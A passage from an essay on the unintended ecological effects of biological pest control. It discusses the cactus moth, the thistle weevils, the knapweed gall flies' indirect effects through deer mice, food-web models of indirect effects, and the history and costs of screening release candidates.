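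People had also moved the moth repeatedly between countries before it reached Florida. Zimmermann, Bloem and Klein trace every population outside its native South American range to the 3,000 eggs shipped from Buenos Aires in 1925. Those eggs supplied Australia, Australia supplied South Africa, and South Africa supplied Nevis. The reasons for thinking the moth safe no longer applied in Nevis, which has native prickly pears.

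The weevil also spread beyond what its assessment covered. People released it to protect pasture, and within 24 years it had reached prairie where there was no weed to control.

A forecast can also mislead when the facts stay the same but people change their minds about what counts as harm. The graziers of Nevis wanted fewer native cacti, and some American ranchers would have welcomed fewer native thistles. A conservation agency today would count both losses as harm, so the moth's release on Nevis, a success by the graziers' standard, may well be a reversal by today's. Nobody can take back a released agent, so later generations will judge it by their own standards.

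Changing values do not excuse everything, though. Americans were already weighing the cactus moth's threat to wildlife in the 1960s, so they could have been concerned about native prickly pears too. The thistle assessors made both a choice about values and a factual mistake. Someone who cared about Platte thistle in 1969 and trusted their assessment would have expected the plant to be fine.

### A fault in the method or in how people used it?

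Louda and Peter Stiling, an ecologist who had studied the cactus moth in Florida, argued in 2004 that these cases showed a weakness in biological control itself. A cage test can show what an insect can eat, but not how many insects there will be in a new landscape, how much they will eat there or what that will do to other species. Louda and Stiling wanted much more ecological evidence before releases, and thought that conservationists in particular should put avoiding harm first.

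Hoddle (2004), in *The Strength of Biological Control in the Battle against Invasive Pests*, replied that the attacks on native thistles were no surprise because the weevil was well known to breed on many thistle species. Hoddle blamed laws that let people spread the insect and the low value that society put on native plants in the 1960s. Hoddle defended the principle of choosing agents by their diet, arguing that applying it strictly would have ruled the weevil out, and recommended using agents with very narrow diets against weeds that have few or no close native relatives. A panel with members from the United States, Canada and Mexico now also considers whether a proposed weed agent might cross borders.

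This reply has a lot of merit. The European surveys alone would give a modern regulator reason to refuse the weevil, and Hinz and colleagues found that about half of all recorded attacks on non-target plants were predictable. The law was also slow. APHIS kept the weevil on its list of insects approved in advance for movement between states until August 2000, three years after the *Science* paper. But although the assessors predicted that the weevil would eat some native thistles, they did not predict that it would remove six-sevenths of a native plant's seed. The sign of the intervention depends on the amount of damage.

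Hoddle's defence is weaker for the cactus moth. Hoddle argues that the moth should not count as a biological control agent in mainland North America because nobody deliberately released it there. That is reasonable when judging whether Florida's officials made a mistake, but the moth probably reached Florida from Caribbean populations that began with deliberate releases, so the damage there belongs in any assessment of the overall effects of releasing cactus moths. Counting Queensland's cleared land as a benefit of biological control but Florida's dead cacti as an unrelated invasion would make the record look better than it is.

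Both sides also cite a second thistle weevil, *Larinus planus*, which is a harder case for Hoddle. Researchers rejected it in the 1960s because it ate too many kinds of thistle, but it reached the United States by accident and was discovered there in 1971. Researchers reassessed it in 1990 because Canadians were interested in using it against Canada thistle, a European weed despite its name. This time they included five native thistles in the tests. Adults seemed to eat less of the native thistles than of Canada thistle, though the difference was not statistically significant. Females laid eggs on two of the native species and larvae developed, but no new adults emerged. The researchers concluded that the weevil was unlikely to form significant populations on native thistles, and state and federal agencies spread it through six western states.

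Hoddle counts this as another failure of regulation, and Louda and colleagues agree that the permits apparently skipped the main scientific review panel. But the agencies had a recent assessment that covered native plants, and its conclusion was wrong. In 1999 researchers found the weevil on Tracy's thistle, an uncommon plant in western Colorado, where it later destroyed 75% of the main seed-producing flower heads. Tracy's thistle is a variety of the wavyleaf thistle, one of the two native species on which the larvae had developed in the tests. The researchers found no sign of the weevil on the Canada thistle growing nearby.

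## The knapweed gall flies: how a harmless specialist did harm indirectly

The thistle weevils harmed native plants by eating them. Two fly species were released against knapweed, a European weed of North American rangeland, and after more than thirty years there was no record of either attacking anything but its target weeds. They probably still harmed some native plants indirectly, because mice ate the flies and then ate the plants' seeds.

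Spotted knapweed had reached North America by 1893, and by 2008 it covered about 3 million hectares, more than half of them in Montana. It crowds out native plants and leaves less for cattle and wildlife to eat. In the early 1970s entomologists began releasing two gall flies, *Urophora affinis* and *Urophora quadrifasciata*, to control it and a close relative, diffuse knapweed. The flies lay eggs in young flower heads, and the larvae make the plant grow woody galls around them, using energy that would have gone into seed. The larvae stay in the dried heads from September to June.

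After ten years, the flies had cut the number of seeds per flower head by a third to a half at two places in western Montana. But knapweed lives for years and produces far more seed than it needs to replace itself, so the stands stayed as thick as before. Platte thistle had no such surplus, so it declined when a weevil destroyed most of its seed. With plenty of knapweed to live on, the flies reached densities hundreds to thousands of times higher than in their native range.

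### Mice and a virus

Deer mice are common native animals that eat seeds and insects. In grassland full of knapweed, fly larvae made up 85% of their diet in winter, when mouse numbers normally fall for lack of food.

Deer mice are also the main carriers of Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that causes a lung disease fatal in more than a third of human cases. Pearson and Callaway (2006), in *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, tested whether the flies were increasing the number of infected mice. At each of eight sites in western Montana they marked out three one-hectare trapping grids, one with knapweed on less than 2% of the ground and two with more than 20%. They trapped mice for four days each spring from 2001 to 2003 and tested their blood for antibodies to the virus. In 2002 and 2003, the grids with dense knapweed had twice as many mice as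 the sparse ones and more than three times as many mice with antibodies.

Mouse numbers seem to have depended on the larvae rather than on knapweed itself or the kind of land it grows on. A drought in the spring of 2000 helped to show this. Knapweed put up about half its usual number of flowering stems that year and the number of larvae fell by 70%, but knapweed covered about as much ground in 2001 as in the next two years. In the spring of 2001, mice were no more common in dense knapweed than elsewhere.

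The result for the virus is less certain. The difference in the number of mice with antibodies only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the difference in the proportion of mice with antibodies did not (p = 0.065). Most of the increase came from the larger number of mice. Pearson and Callaway did not measure human infections, but they note that knapweed often grows thickest on disturbed ground near houses and outbuildings, and people usually catch the virus indoors.

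An experiment gives better evidence that the flies increased the number of mice. Pearson and Fletcher (2008), in *Mitigating Exotic Impacts*, randomly chose half of each of four grassland plots. In May 2000 a helicopter sprayed those halves with a herbicide that kills knapweed, which the flies need to live. By 2001 the sprayed halves had only 7% as many larvae as the unsprayed halves, and over the following years they had about half as many mice. Only 4% of the mice crossed between the two halves, so the difference came mainly from poorer survival in the sprayed halves.

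Spraying removed both the weed and the flies, so the experiment could not fully separate their effects. But the other insects that mice eat did not decline, and earlier studies had found that mice avoid knapweed that has no larvae. Together with the drought result, this is strong evidence that the flies roughly doubled the number of mice.

### What the mice did to native plants

In *Weed-Biocontrol Insects Reduce Native-Plant Recruitment Through Second-Order Apparent Competition* (2008), Pearson and Callaway used the same four plots to study arrowleaf balsamroot, a native wildflower with large seeds, and bluebunch wheatgrass, a native grass with smaller ones. They first put out dishes of seed in cages that only mice could enter. The mice took 2 to 20 times as much balsamroot seed as wheatgrass seed. In 2002, when mice were plentiful, they took less seed on the sprayed ground, where there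 were fewer mice.

Pearson and Callaway then scattered 100 seeds of each plant in cages that let mice in and in cages that kept them out. They added no seed to a third set of cages, to measure how many seedlings would have come up anyway. Mice reduced the number of balsamroot seedlings that survived their first year by 90–97%, and the number of wheatgrass seedlings by 33–53%.

Those percentages include seeds that mice would have eaten even without the flies. The flies are responsible only for the damage done by the extra mice, and the evidence for that damage is weaker. When both plants were analyzed together, spraying did not significantly change how much mice reduced seedling survival (p = 0.49). For balsamroot alone, mice did less damage on sprayed ground, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05). The herbicide also killed so many balsamroot seedlings that the plant did worse than it would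 have without spraying.

Ecologists call this effect apparent competition. One species harms another by feeding the other's enemy, so the two seem to be competing. Here the knapweed feeds the flies, the flies feed the mice, and the mice eat the seeds of native plants but almost no knapweed seeds.

Pearson and Fletcher concluded that knapweed invasions had become "more problematic than before *Urophora* were introduced". That is probably right for balsamroot while the flies were not controlling the weed, and it would make the release a sign reversal in its effect on balsamroot. But the balsamroot experiments followed only seeds and young seedlings, so they did not show a fall in the number of adult plants like the one the Nebraska fieldwork found for Platte thistle.

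### The weed declined after all

While some ecologists were calling the flies a failure, entomologists at Montana State University and the US Department of Agriculture found that knapweed had begun to disappear from parts of western Montana. *Influence of Seed Head–Attacking Biological Control Agents on Spotted Knapweed Reproductive Potential* (Story, Smith and colleagues, 2008) compared seed counts from 1974 and 1975, around the time of the first fly release, with counts from 2004 and 2005. Seeds per square metre had fallen by 96% at one location and 99% at the other.

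In the early 1990s, entomologists released two species of weevil that also destroyed knapweed seeds. Each weevil larva destroyed about 12 seeds, and each larva of the more common fly destroyed about two. But the flies were more numerous, and they attacked flower heads that the weevils missed.

Story and colleagues attribute the long delay to living seed stored in the soil. The soil held an average of 281 seeds per square metre at four sites where knapweed was still thick, and 19 at four sites where it had almost gone. In the curve they fitted to these sites, the number of plants barely changes until the soil holds only about 160 seeds per square metre, and then it drops steeply. Insects could therefore destroy seed for decades without any visible effect on the weed. In central Montana, where the insects had been established for only 10 to 15 years, the soil still held more than 4,000 seeds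 per square metre.

This is plausible, but the threshold comes from just eight sites. Fewer plants also drop fewer seeds, so the small seed stores may be partly a result of the decline rather than its cause. Ortega, Pearson and colleagues (2012) note in *Population-level compensation impedes biological control of an invasive forb* that some people credited the decline to biological control and others to drought. In their experiment, insects killed adult knapweed plants, but young plants replaced them, so the weed stayed just as dense and the native grass hardly benefited.

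A weevil that attacks the roots may have done more than the flies to control knapweed. Montana's Western Agricultural Research Center gives it most of the credit and says it has cut knapweed density by 95% at some of the center's study sites. *A 20-year evaluation of successes with biological control of spotted knapweed* (Seastedt and Knochel, 2021) reports that knapweed fell from about 50 stems per square metre to none over 14 years at a Colorado site with plenty of competing grasses. A site without the root weevil still had 40 stems per square metre in 2020. *Variable biological control of spotted knapweed in British Columbia* also reports mixed results. Knapweed has declined across the province over the long term, but a number of sites still have healthy stands.

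The flies' net effect therefore depends on the period considered. For their first twenty years or more, they fed mice and did little visible good. If they later helped to reduce the knapweed, their net effect on native plants may since have become positive. Story and colleagues expect the extra food for mice to be temporary, because the flies will decline with the knapweed. But if the root weevil would have controlled the knapweed without the flies, their main effect was to increase the number of mice.

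### Adding up the paths

The flies affected native plants in two ways. They helped them by weakening the weed, and they harmed them by feeding the mice. In a simplified version with no feedback loops, we can multiply the strengths of the links along each path and then subtract:

Effect on native plant = (fly's suppression of weed × weed's harm to native) − (fly's boost to mice × mice's harm to native)

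As an example with invented numbers, suppose the fly suppresses the weed with a strength of only 0.1, and the weed harms the native plant with a strength of 0.5. The fly also boosts the mice by 0.6, and the mice harm the plant by 0.3. The fly's net effect on the plant is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.13, so the plant is worse off. If suppression rises to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the net effect becomes 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.12. The sign changes when suppression reaches 0.36.

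Host-range testing checks whether the fly eats the native plant, which the gall flies do not. It doesn't measure any of these four strengths.

Real food webs do have loops. When the fly suppresses the weed, it reduces its own food supply, so there are fewer flies for the mice to eat. If that halved the boost to the mice, from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect in the second case would rise from +0.12 to +0.21. Another loop works against the native plant, because mice that eat larvae leave fewer adult flies to attack the weed. Story and colleagues think this has made the flies less effective.

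Ecologists have a general method for adding up all the paths, including the loops. It predicts the effects of a press perturbation, a sustained push on one species, such as continually adding animals to keep its numbers high. The method starts with the interaction matrix *A*, a table of each species' direct effects on its own growth and that of every other species. If *p* is the push and *x* is the resulting change in each species' abundance, a community near equilibrium settles when *Ax* + *p* = 0. Ecologists therefore use the inverse of the matrix to calculate the long-run changes, *x* = −*A*⁻¹*p*.

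The inverse contains the indirect effects as well as the direct ones. To see this, choose units in which each species limits its own growth with a strength of −1, and let *B* be the matrix of effects between different species. Then *A* = *B* − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, and when the series converges,

−*A*⁻¹ = *I* + *B* + *B*² + *B*³ + …

The term *B* contains the direct effects, *B*² the effects that pass through one other species, *B*³ the effects that pass through two, and so on. In the simplified fly example, both paths pass through one other species, so the whole calculation is a single entry of *B*². If the network has loops, the series never ends, because an effect can go round a loop any number of times.

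### How often the sign is unclear

Measuring every interaction in a real community is usually impossible, so ecologists have asked how much they can predict from rough information. In *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2002) first used only the signs of the interactions. Their model of a plankton community with five parts had 25 possible responses to a press on one part. For eight of them, every contribution had the same sign, so the direction was certain. For five, the positive and negative contributions were equal in number, so the direction could not be predicted from the signs. The other 12 had contributions of both signs, but more of one than the other.

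Dambacher and colleagues then assigned random strengths to the interactions in 18 models. They concluded that predicting an effect from the signs of the interactions is generally reliable if at least three-quarters of the contributions to that effect have the same sign. The simplified fly example has one path that helps the native plant and one that harms it, so nobody could have predicted from a diagram of who eats whom which effect would be larger.

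Rough estimates of interaction strengths may not be enough to predict the direction of an effect either. In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis took model food webs whose interaction strengths were known only to within about a factor of ten, and calculated the long-run effects of steadily adding or removing members of each species. Many of the effects could be positive or negative, depending on which plausible strengths Yodzis used. Often it was also unclear which species would respond most. Yodzis warned against assuming even that adding predators will leave fewer prey.

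Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, saw something similar in an experiment. They filled eight large plastic enclosures with water and plankton and put three young perch, which eat animal plankton, in each of four of them. After 28 days the animal plankton as a whole had grown faster in the enclosures with fish. For most kinds of plankton, though, they could not say with 90% confidence whether the fish had a positive or negative effect. Some of that uncertainty may be noise, since they had only four enclosures of each type. The direction of the effect was clearer for broad groups than for single kinds, and after four weeks than after two.

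Kawatsu's *Unraveling emergent network indeterminacy in complex ecosystems* (2024) used random matrix theory, which studies the typical behaviour of large matrices with random entries. The results suggest that unpredictable signs are common in food webs that predators control from the top down, but unlikely in large communities where species mainly compete with or help one another. A single community can also respond predictably to one push and unpredictably to another.

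That is awkward for biological control, which works by adding a consumer and hoping for top-down control. Some forecasting is still possible, because most unintended outcomes come from simple pathways. The path from the flies to balsamroot passes only through mice, and a biologist could have looked for it by asking which local animals eat insects in winter and what else they eat. The size of the effect would have been much harder to predict.

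### When an agent that works is also safer

The gall flies fit the theory that a partly effective specialist can be more dangerous than a fully effective one. In a review of such cases, Pearson and Callaway argue that how strongly a biocontrol agent affects its target matters at least as much as how narrow its diet is.

A fly that Australia introduced against bitou bush, an invasive South African shrub, supports their argument. The fly breeds in bitou bush seeds and is highly specific to its host, but it became abundant without reducing the shrub much. *Apparent competition can compromise the safety of highly specific biocontrol agents* (Carvalheiro, Buckley and Ventim, 2008) compared 17 local food webs and found that the fly was associated with losses among the local insects. The fly shares some predators and parasites with native insects that eat native plants' seeds. The most likely explanation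 is that the extra flies supported more of these enemies, which then killed more native insects. But the study compared places and did not run an experiment, so something else about the places with many flies could have contributed.

Being effective makes a biocontrol agent safer only if its numbers fall along with the target's. We can reasonably expect this of a specialist, but not of a generalist, which can live on other prey. The agent also has to work soon enough. If the seed-bank explanation is right, the gall flies needed decades of help from other insects, and the mice were eating balsamroot seed during that time.

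Damaging a weed may also fail to help its neighbours. *Biological-control herbivores may increase competitive ability of the noxious weed Centaurea maculosa* (1999) reports evidence that knapweed may do more harm to nearby plants when insects are feeding on it. In the simplified calculation, the insects would then increase the weed's harm to the native plant, and the benefit could shrink or disappear. Even if the weed declines, another weed may take its place.

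An agent can also do harm by succeeding, if native animals have come to depend on the weed. Tamarisk, a Eurasian shrub, has replaced willows along many rivers in the American Southwest, and the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher often nests in it. In 2001 the US Department of Agriculture began open releases of a leaf beetle that eats tamarisk. The beetle can strip the shrubs bare during the nesting season, exposing eggs and chicks to heat and predators. The department ended its release programme in 2010, but by then the beetles were spreading on their own. The flycatchers may eventually do well where willows grow back, but that takes years, and the birds need nesting sites in the meantime.

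## How releases came to be screened, and what screening changed

Nobody had to show that the cane toad, the rosy wolfsnail or the thistle weevil was safe for native wildlife before releasing it. Today, testing a new biocontrol agent and getting a US permit to release it takes three to fifteen years and costs $1–2 million, according to Undark. Recorded attacks on the wrong species have become less common as the rules have tightened. Screening probably explains much of the decline, but other things changed too. Some safe and useful agents now fail to get permits.

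### From crops to native plants

The earliest tests of weed-eating insects were meant to protect only crops. People who imported insects to kill other insects usually ran no tests, because a wasp that lays its eggs in caterpillars does not threaten crops. *Exotic biological control agents*, by Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, reports that some importers preferred a natural enemy with a broad diet, since it could live on other prey when the pest was scarce. Australia's Quarantine Act of 1908, one of the first laws to cover such imports, guarded only against agents that might become farm pests themselves.

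Testing a specialist insect only on crops does not show whether it will attack native plants. A thistle-eating weevil will refuse wheat, maize and apples whether or not it would eat native thistles. In 1968 the entomologists Peter Harris and Helmut Zwölfer proposed choosing test plants by how closely they are related to the weed, and A. J. Wapshere developed the method in an influential 1974 paper. The tester starts with the weed's closest relatives, in the same genus, and works outwards through its family to more distant plants. If the insect refuses everything at one distance, it is unlikely to accept anything further away. *Editorial overview* (Müller-Schärer and Schaffner, 2020) traces the idea to research on butterflies and on plant chemistry. Related plants tend to share the traits by which specialist insects recognise their food.

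Hinz and colleagues (2019) reviewed agents released against weeds up to 2008 and found that 76% of recorded attacks on non-target plants were on members of the weed's own family. Most of the other attacks happened during brief outbreaks, when hungry insects spread to whatever grew nearby. The rest came from five insects with broad diets, which people released against the shrub lantana before 1960 with little or no testing.

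Wapshere's method did not settle which country's plants to test, and for years testers mostly used the weed's relatives from its home region, as they did with the thistle weevil. Critics helped change this practice. Francis Howarth, an entomologist in Hawaii, asked in 1983 whether biological control was a panacea or a Pandora's box, and published an influential review of its environmental effects in 1991. In 1996 Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling argued that regulators should presume an agent harmful until it was proven safe, and that the scarcity of recorded harm was weak evidence of safety because so few people had looked for it. The Nebraska thistle results appeared a year later.

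Australia passed a Biological Control Act in 1984. In the 1990s, Australia and New Zealand became the first countries to change their laws to cover the side effects of agents released against insects. New Zealand has regulated biological control under its Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act since 1998.

The United States has no law specifically for biological control and relies on several general ones. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions, although the policies relevant to biological control came only in the 1990s. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects listed species, and the Plant Protection Act of 2000 covers the import and release of biological control agents. Countries without their own rules are expected to follow an international standard on risk assessment, which applies to the 168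 members of the International Plant Protection Convention.

### What an application involves today

A researcher who wants to release a foreign beetle to control a weed in the United States first has to find out whether everyone agrees that the plant is a weed. Sheppard, Paynter and colleagues (2019), in *The Application of Classical Biological Control for the Management of Established Invasive Alien Species*, recommend consulting farmers, conservation groups, forest managers and the public at this stage, because a release is permanent.

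The researcher then goes to the weed's home region to see which insects live on it and what else they eat there. An incomplete survey can miss a plant that the insect will later attack. In 1995 Australia released a sap-sucking bug, *Aconophora compressa*, to control lantana, and it began attacking fiddlewood, a popular garden tree. Later surveys in Mexico, where the bug comes from, found small numbers of it on fiddlewood. If the Australians had known that, they would probably have tested the bug on the tree.

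The researcher then lists the plants to test, following Wapshere's order but now using DNA to work out which plants are related, and adds crops, garden plants and threatened species. Researchers tested one beetle on 123 plant species from 35 families before its release in Florida in 2003. When the target is an insect, relatedness is a weaker guide to what a parasitic wasp will attack, so Hajek and colleagues advise including unrelated insects that share the pest's habitat or way of life.

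Researchers run two main kinds of feeding test in quarantine. In a no-choice test, the insect gets one plant and must eat it or starve. These tests show which plants the insect can live on, which biologists call its fundamental host range. In a choice test, the insect can pick between the weed and other plants, which better indicates what it will eat in the wild. A wild insect usually uses fewer plants than it can live on, because it searches by sight and smell, prefers some plants to others, and may never encounter some of those it could eat.

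No-choice tests therefore tend to exaggerate the danger to other plants. Choice tests can miss it, because a seed-eating insect that prefers the weed in a cage may emerge in the field when the weed has no seed pods and only other plants' seeds are available.

Many insects can survive, though poorly, on some relative of the weed, so the regulator has to decide how much survival matters. In 2015 Quentin Paynter and colleagues compared laboratory results with field surveys for agents already living in New Zealand. They divided each insect's performance on a test plant by its performance on the weed. Downey and Paterson (2016), in *Encompassing the relative non-target risks from agents and their alien plant targets*, describe the result as a threshold above which the chance of attack in the field jumped from almost zero to near certainty. For survival, the lowest ratio at which Paynter's group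 found attack was 0.34. If 80% of larvae survive on the weed, attack becomes a risk when about 27% survive on the test plant (0.80 × 0.34 ≈ 0.27).

A threshold that high makes testing much more practical. If 27% of larvae can survive on a plant, a batch of ten will all die only about 4% of the time (0.73¹⁰), so even a small test would usually reveal the problem. If only 2% can survive, all ten will die 82% of the time, and the researcher would need about 150 larvae for a 95% chance of seeing a survivor. A regulator who objects to any survival at all therefore requires very large tests to detect survival that may be too rare to matter.

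But the threshold comes from only 23 agents in one country. Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts* reports that a North American study supported the approach but also found that common screening methods cannot eliminate the risk without rejecting some safe agents.

After getting the results, the researcher petitions APHIS, following a procedure that Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues described in 2014 in *Successes We May Not Have Had*. A panel representing federal agencies, other organisations, Canada and Mexico makes a recommendation, which APHIS may ignore. If the panel is in favour, APHIS consults tribal nations and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which can object on behalf of threatened species. APHIS then writes an environmental assessment. If it finds no significant impact, it issues a permit for all 48 mainland states.

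Somebody should check after the release whether the forecast was right. Downey and Paterson wrote in 2016 that looking for harm to other species was still neither required nor routine. The entomologist George Heimpel told Undark that funding is easier to get while the pest is still causing problems.

### Attacks before and after

Hinz and colleagues sorted weed-control agents by the date of their first release and counted how many had attacked native or useful plants in the field. They also counted releases, because people often release one agent in several countries.

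| Measure | Up to 1960 | 1991–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recorded attacking a non-target plant | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Releases followed by such an attack | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Agents causing sustained attack | 12% | 1% |

An attack on a plant other than the weed is sustained if the agent can keep a population going on that plant even without the weed. Sustained attack is the kind most likely to reduce a plant's numbers, as the thistle weevil did in Nebraska. Milder kinds fade when the weed and the agent decline. Of the agents first released after 1990, only *Aconophora* and a moth released against gorse caused sustained attack.

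The falls in the share of releases (p < 0.001) and in sustained attack (p = 0.021) are statistically significant. The fall in the share of agents is just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.061). Undark reports that a 2020 update by Hinz's group extends the trend, from nearly 20% of agents released before 1960 to about 5% of those released between 2009 and 2016.

The best evidence on agents released against insects concerns their diets. *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* (Van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) classified 158 species of parasitoids introduced between 1985 and 2015 by the range of hosts they attack. Parasitoids are insects whose young grow in or on another insect and kill it. The share that attacked only a single genus or species rose from 22% in the first decade to 38% in the second and 68% in the third. Over the same period,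 the share that attacked a whole family of insects or more fell from 50% to 12%. Importers were therefore choosing insects with narrower diets, which should mean less harm, though the study did not measure whether it did.

### What the tests missed

Screening has failed far more often because nobody ran a test than because a test gave the wrong answer. Hinz and colleagues examined 132 cases of attack on non-target plants and judged that 70 of them, or 53%, were predictable from what researchers knew before the release. In 58 of the other 62 cases, nobody had tested the plant. In the remaining four, researchers had tested it and wrongly cleared it.

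In two of the four mistakes, involving a seed beetle released against broom and a gall wasp released against an Australian wattle, researchers had run only choice tests. The gorse moth had passed its tests, but people also released moths from a different population. A leaf beetle that had refused sunflowers ate them in the field when pollen from its usual host landed on their leaves. None of these attacks significantly damaged the plants.

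Müller-Schärer and Schaffner say that predictions from pre-release tests are more than 99% accurate. That figure fairly describes how rarely a tested plant is attacked unexpectedly, but it overstates how well the screening process works as a whole, because it doesn't count the 58 attacks on untested plants as errors and it counts a release as a success if nobody looked for damage afterward.

The 70 cases counted as predictable include 21 in which researchers had reason to expect some attack but underestimated how much there would be. Of those 21, 19 involved thistle insects in North America, including the thistle weevil.

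### Did screening cause the improvement?

One rival explanation is that newer agents have had less time to be found eating the wrong plant. By the 2019 review, an agent released in 1950 had been out for almost seventy years, while one released in 2008 had been out for about eleven, which may not be enough. iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol* says that an agent can take 5 to 30 years to reach its full effect on a weed, and its effects on other plants may be just as slow. The thistle weevil had been in North America for more than two decades before anyone measured what it did to Platte thistle. The problem is worse for the 2020 update, whose newest agents had been out for only about four years.

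A fairer comparison would count only the attacks recorded within, say, ten years of each release. Hinz and colleagues did not do this, so the table probably exaggerates the improvement. There is also a bias in the other direction, because hardly anyone was looking for damage to native plants in 1950. Hinz and colleagues think they have undercounted attacks by the early generalists, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

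The kinds of attack that still happen are better evidence. Plants that nobody had tested accounted for 54% of attacks by agents from 1961–1990, but only 16% of attacks by agents from 1991–2008. The share of attacks that researchers had predicted, or could have, rose from 33% to 70%. Better lists of test plants would explain this change. A shorter wait would reduce the number of recorded attacks, but there is no obvious reason why it would change the mix like this. The 70% figure also means that regulators could have foreseen most of the recent attacks.

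Formal testing does not fully explain why insect releases became safer. Hajek and colleagues cite a survey on the Hawaiian island of Kauai that found no documented harm to native moths and butterflies from any parasitoid released after 1945. But Australian researchers began testing such agents on other insects only in the 1980s, and most countries started later. Importers may have become choosier once they stopped releasing nearly everything they found on a pest.

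Fewer releases don't explain the fall in harm. They would reduce the number of bad outcomes but not the percentage, and the number of releases against weeds was still rising over the period in the table. However, some countries mostly reuse agents that have already proved safe elsewhere, which lowers the rate of attack per release without any improvement in testing. Reuse is a sensible way to choose an agent, but it doesn't help with a new one.

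Hinz and colleagues left indirect effects out of these figures because so few cases are on record. The table would count the knapweed gall flies as harmless because they kept to their target weeds. Screeners have some ways to spot such problems. In New Zealand, they now give low priority to a candidate if a native relative lives in a similar way on the same weed, according to Landcare Research. Wasps that attack the native insect will probably attack the newcomer too, which weakens it as an agent and risks the kind of harm linked to the bitou bush fly in Australia.

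But these checks are far cruder than a feeding test, and they would never detect some problems. A sap-sucking insect released to control broom in New Zealand in 1993 turned out to be carrying a bacterium then unknown to science. Researchers are now concerned that the bacterium could spread to other plants.

Screening has probably made sustained attacks on native plants much rarer, though perhaps not by the factor of twelve that the table implies. There is very little evidence on whether screening has reduced indirect harm.

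### What caution costs

Introductions of insects to control other insects have been falling since the 1980s. Hajek and colleagues attribute this partly to safety rules, because fewer candidates now qualify and each takes longer to test. But since 2002 researchers have also faced rules on access to genetic resources that let a country require permission and a share of the benefits before anyone exports its insects. Nobody has separated the two effects, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the safety rules.

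Individual refusals are easier to judge. Researchers applied to release a weevil against yellow starthistle, a weed of western rangeland. The weevil could develop on safflower, an oil crop, in no-choice tests, but it did not attack safflower in five field experiments, and nobody had ever found it on safflower in the region where both are native. The expert panel recommended release, but APHIS refused because the weevil might harm a crop.

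Hinz and colleagues reasoned that a regulator who refused that weevil would also have refused some of the most successful biological control agents, and they named five. One is a leaf beetle that the United States released in 1945 against St John's wort, a weed that had spread over more than 800,000 hectares of California. The beetle reduced the weed to less than 1% of that area and saved farmers over $20 million between 1953 and 1959. It also eats some of the weed's native relatives, but one that often grows alongside St John's wort has remained common.

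Another example is the Florida beetle that was tested on 123 plants. It attacks tropical soda apple, a spiny pasture weed. In the tests it laid an average of 68 eggs on the weed and 0.2 on aubergine, and a few larvae grew up on aubergine in Argentina. A survey of 30 unsprayed aubergine fields in South America found none of the beetles. Since the release, the weed has declined by up to 90% at some dense sites, and no Florida grower has reported damage to aubergines. But a rule that disqualifies an insect for any development on a crop would have blocked the release because of those few larvae.

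These cases show that strict rules can block good agents. They don't show how often this happens, because Hinz and colleagues chose cases that had turned out well. Even so, they would approve only three of the five on present evidence and want more field tests of the other two. They left out the thistle weevil because they think a regulator would be right to refuse it.

A fair account of screening has to include both the harmful agents it approves and the safe ones it rejects. In an invented example, 10 of 100 candidate agents would do serious harm, and a strict rule stops nine of those along with 40 of the 90 safe ones. The rule is worth having only if an average harmful release does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as an average safe one does good (40 ÷ 9). If the harm includes extinctions, it could easily be that large. But if most of the safe agents would have saved a threatened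 species, the rule could do more damage than it prevents.

The average gain is also hard to pin down. Müller-Schärer and Schaffner report that 55% of the established weed agents whose effect researchers could assess did medium to heavy damage to their targets. The Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a less favorable review of more than 425 papers, led by the Garden's Kayri Havens. Fewer than 3% of the papers both had a design that could detect a decline in the weed and found a measurable effect. The other agents may still have worked, because a badly designed study can miss a real success, but the weak evidence means that regulators often have to guess at the benefit they are giving up.

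The wiliwili tree, an important part of Hawaii's endangered dry forests, seems to have benefited greatly from an approved release. In 2005 a foreign gall wasp reached the islands and began laying eggs in the trees' new growth. The trees lost their leaves, and many died. Conservationists started storing seed in case the species died out in the wild. In 2008, with government approval, state researchers released another wasp, from Africa, whose young eat the gall wasp's larvae, and it brought the pest under control.

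Mark Wright, an insect ecologist at the University of Hawaii, told Undark that without the release the trees would "potentially be extinct now". This is one expert's estimate, and Wright is an advocate of biological control. Still, people took the danger seriously enough at the time to collect seeds. The release came only three years after the pest arrived, and a fifteen-year wait might have left few trees to save.

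### Weighing benefits as well as risks

American regulators have little room to weigh an agent's benefits against its harm. If APHIS has reason to believe that an agent endangers farming or a listed species, it must by law refuse a permit, however much good the agent might do. New Zealand's regulators can approve a release if they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm.

New Zealand's handling of two similar beetles shows the difference. A 2011 review concluded that the St John's wort beetle, one of the country's great successes, would fail a modern assessment. Regulators later considered a relative of that beetle for use against tutsan, another weed in the St John's wort genus. This second beetle could live on native plants of the same genus in the laboratory, so a strict rule would have excluded it. But its scores on those plants were well below Paynter's threshold, and the regulators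 approved it.

In practice the contrast with other countries is less sharp. Downey and Paterson note that regulators have often released agents that they expected to attack some native plants, because they thought the weed was worse. They had no standard method for deciding this, so the risk they accepted varied from case to case. Downey and Paterson propose rating the agent and the weed on the same scale, by how likely each is to harm native species and how badly. This is difficult for many weeds because nobody has recorded which native species they endanger.

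Weighing benefits against risks doesn't prevent harm if the estimates are wrong, as they were for the thistle weevil. New Zealand has a better chance of catching such mistakes because it pays for surveys after release. Surveyors found that eight of 33 weed agents attacked plants other than their targets, a higher share than the world average, probably because people there look harder. The damage was minor at worst. Paynter told Undark that the surveys had found nothing "particularly bad" but had shown where the tests should have been better.

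## How often biological control did harm: counting the record

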